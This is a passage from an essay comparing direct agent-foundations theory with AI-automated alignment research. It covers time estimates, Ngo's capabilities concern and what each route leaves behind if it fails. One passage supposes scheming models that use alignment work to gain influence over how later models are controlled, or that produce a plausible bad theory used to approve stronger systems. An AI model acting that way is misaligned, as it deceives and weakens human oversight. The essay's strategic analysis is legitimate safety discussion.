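Another suggestion from the same discussion was to try the theory on existing systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, has to estimate the outcome of calculations too long to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. Researchers could test whether a theory of logical uncertainty helps them find out how the program might fail. Dewey said attempts to apply the theory to real systems were the most likely thing to raise his estimate.

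The AI route has an advantage for research that starts with real networks, because automated researchers can run experiments on them. The advantage is much smaller for agent foundations, because a definition of trust written by a model is no closer to describing a neural network than the same definition written by a person.

### Work that has to happen in order

Direct work can begin at once, but it is slow. One participant in these debates expects that even after somebody finds a workable way to define what people would want on reflection, the rest of the work will take decades. He compares this to expected utility, which theorists proposed many decades ago and are still confused about how to apply to bargaining. If a company builds superintelligence before then, most of the unfinished theory will be of little use.

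Soares, replying to Dewey, argued for starting early anyway. He expects that methods for directing a system's thinking at the right problem, in the right way, will be particularly hard to develop from scratch late in a project. Designers without the theory will have to rely more on guesswork and trial and error for their most important decisions.

The AI route starts later but may then go much faster. Systems that are good at experiments and proofs will probably arrive before systems that are good at definitions. How much people lose by waiting depends on what the systems speed up.

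Suppose that people stop work on the theory for three years, then start again with AI systems that make all of the work five times as fast. They can do the three years of missed work in about seven months, so stopping was a small mistake. But if the systems speed up only the proofs, and progress depends mostly on people learning from one failed definition what to look for in the next, the systems will do little to make up the lost time.

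The real situation is probably somewhere between these. Suppose the theory needs 50 years of work at the present pace, with 40 spent on proofs and searches and 10 on judgements that people have to make in sequence. If AI systems do the proofs and searches 20 times as fast, that part takes two years and the whole job takes 12. If they do it instantly, the job still takes 10. Adding more copies of a model won't reduce those 10 years, because each judgement depends on the one before.

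Models may also produce definitions faster than people can judge them. Suppose that 20 people know the subject well enough to judge a new definition, and each definition takes one of them a day. If models produce 1,000 definitions a day, tests would have to reject 98% of them for the judges to keep up. Better tests would therefore save more time than faster models would, and people currently write the tests.

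AI systems may eventually take over the judging as well. A model can also work through failed attempts in order, much faster than a person can. But people would then need a reason to rely on its judgements about definitions, and they can get one only by comparing those judgements with their own or with those of somebody they trust. That comparison uses up some of the time that the model saves.

### What is left if a route fails

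Even if theorists never find a complete account of agency, they will still have partial results. Rice and Manheim mention logical induction, a formal way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It also addresses several problems in philosophy and probability theory. The research on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code contributes to game theory. More people would also know why the obvious definitions of trust don't work. These are modest gains for a career's work, and they don't help much if somebody else has built a dangerous system in the meantime.

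The AI route can also leave behind useful proof tools and many experimental results, but how it fails matters more. If a company's models are bad at theory, the company loses some time and knows it. If the models produce a bad theory that looks good, people may use it to approve a more capable system. And if the models are scheming, having them work on alignment gives them influence over the methods people will use to control later models. A human theorist can also write a convincing bad theory, but getting one that way usually doesn't require building a system as capable as the best researchers.

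So failing at direct work would be safer than failing at the AI route if nobody else were building advanced AI. But others are building it, which is the main reason people who would prefer to trust human labour still look to AI systems for help.

### Ngo's complaint

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different worry in August 2026, that building automated alignment researchers closely resembles advancing AI capabilities. A system that can propose an idea about neural networks, write the code to test it and interpret the results can use the same skills to make networks more capable. OpenAI's planned researcher is supposed to do both alignment and capabilities work. Even if developers intend a system only for alignment research, they can decide to use it for capabilities after they have built it.

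Leike's older answer, that AI systems will take over machine learning research anyway, still partly applies. It is more persuasive when a small team uses a company's existing models than when a company cites alignment as a reason to build stronger ones.

An early contributor to agent foundations had a low opinion of the field and thought it had little bearing on present systems. This doesn't rebut Ngo, since building automated researchers could be dangerous even if agent foundations is useless. But it makes his complaint harder to act on, because researchers who stop building them need something better to do, and on this view agent foundations isn't obviously better.

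Agent foundations has faced the same charge. Rice and Manheim report that Dai gave up his own research on decision theory partly because he worried that better theories would help people build capable AI sooner. In a later comment, Dai said that he could easily imagine MIRI's work being either irrelevant or actively harmful, and that he didn't know how to tell whether its overall effect was good. So far irrelevance looks like the greater risk. If nobody has managed to apply the theory to a real system, as Dewey found in 2017, it can't have made those systems much more capable. An automated researcher is different because a company can immediately use it to help build the next model.

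### Theorists who pose the questions

The two routes depend on each other more than the debate about them suggests. Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky's view that any technique that makes it into a safe AI will have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long. He thought most of the benefit of the research comes from stating problems precisely enough for people to see that they are unsolved, and then from the simpler properties of a solution. He said this in 2016, when a precisely stated problem might go years before anyone worked on it, whereas a theorist can now state a problem and give it to a model the same afternoon.

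Work on trust in successors might go like this. A theorist proposes that the parent program may trust a successor if it can prove that the successor never causes a disaster. A model finds that a successor that never does anything meets this condition, so the theorist adds that the successor must also press a certain button at some point. The model then finds that the new requirement is outside the restricted class of statements for which Fallenstein and Soares's infinite sequence of formal systems provides trust. A computer could disprove any false statement in that class by finding a single moment when it fails. No single moment can show that the successor will never press the button, because it might still press it later.

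The theorist could require a press by noon tomorrow, which a computer can check. But the agent in the original example doesn't care when it presses the button, and a deadline might distort its other choices. Somebody has to decide whether the repaired definition still fits the original question. The model has saved the theorist perhaps a week of work on two bad definitions, and the theorist now has a better idea of what the third must do.

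Direct work on the theory also prepares people to judge what the models produce. Recent work includes the results on successor trust that Demski and colleagues published in 2025, and related work that the MATS programme has supported in 2026. Private donors provide some of the funding. One of them has grown more sceptical about paying for conferences in general, but is less worried about those in agent foundations.

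Rice and Manheim conclude that most people in these debates see value in a portfolio of approaches. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle how large each part should be. Money and talented people are limited, and a mathematician who spends five years on decision theory can't spend them studying the inner workings of neural networks. If AI systems soon learn to find and judge definitions as well as the best theorists, those five years will have contributed very little.

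One participant in a more recent discussion described two situations in which agent foundations seems most useful. In the first, progress in AI stalls and people have time to work out the theory themselves. In the second, people build AI systems that can do alignment research, agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and use the systems on the remaining problems, possibly starting from existing theory. The people overseeing them would use that theory too. They would need to know the subject before the first results came in, so somebody would have to train them while the systems were still too weak to do the work.
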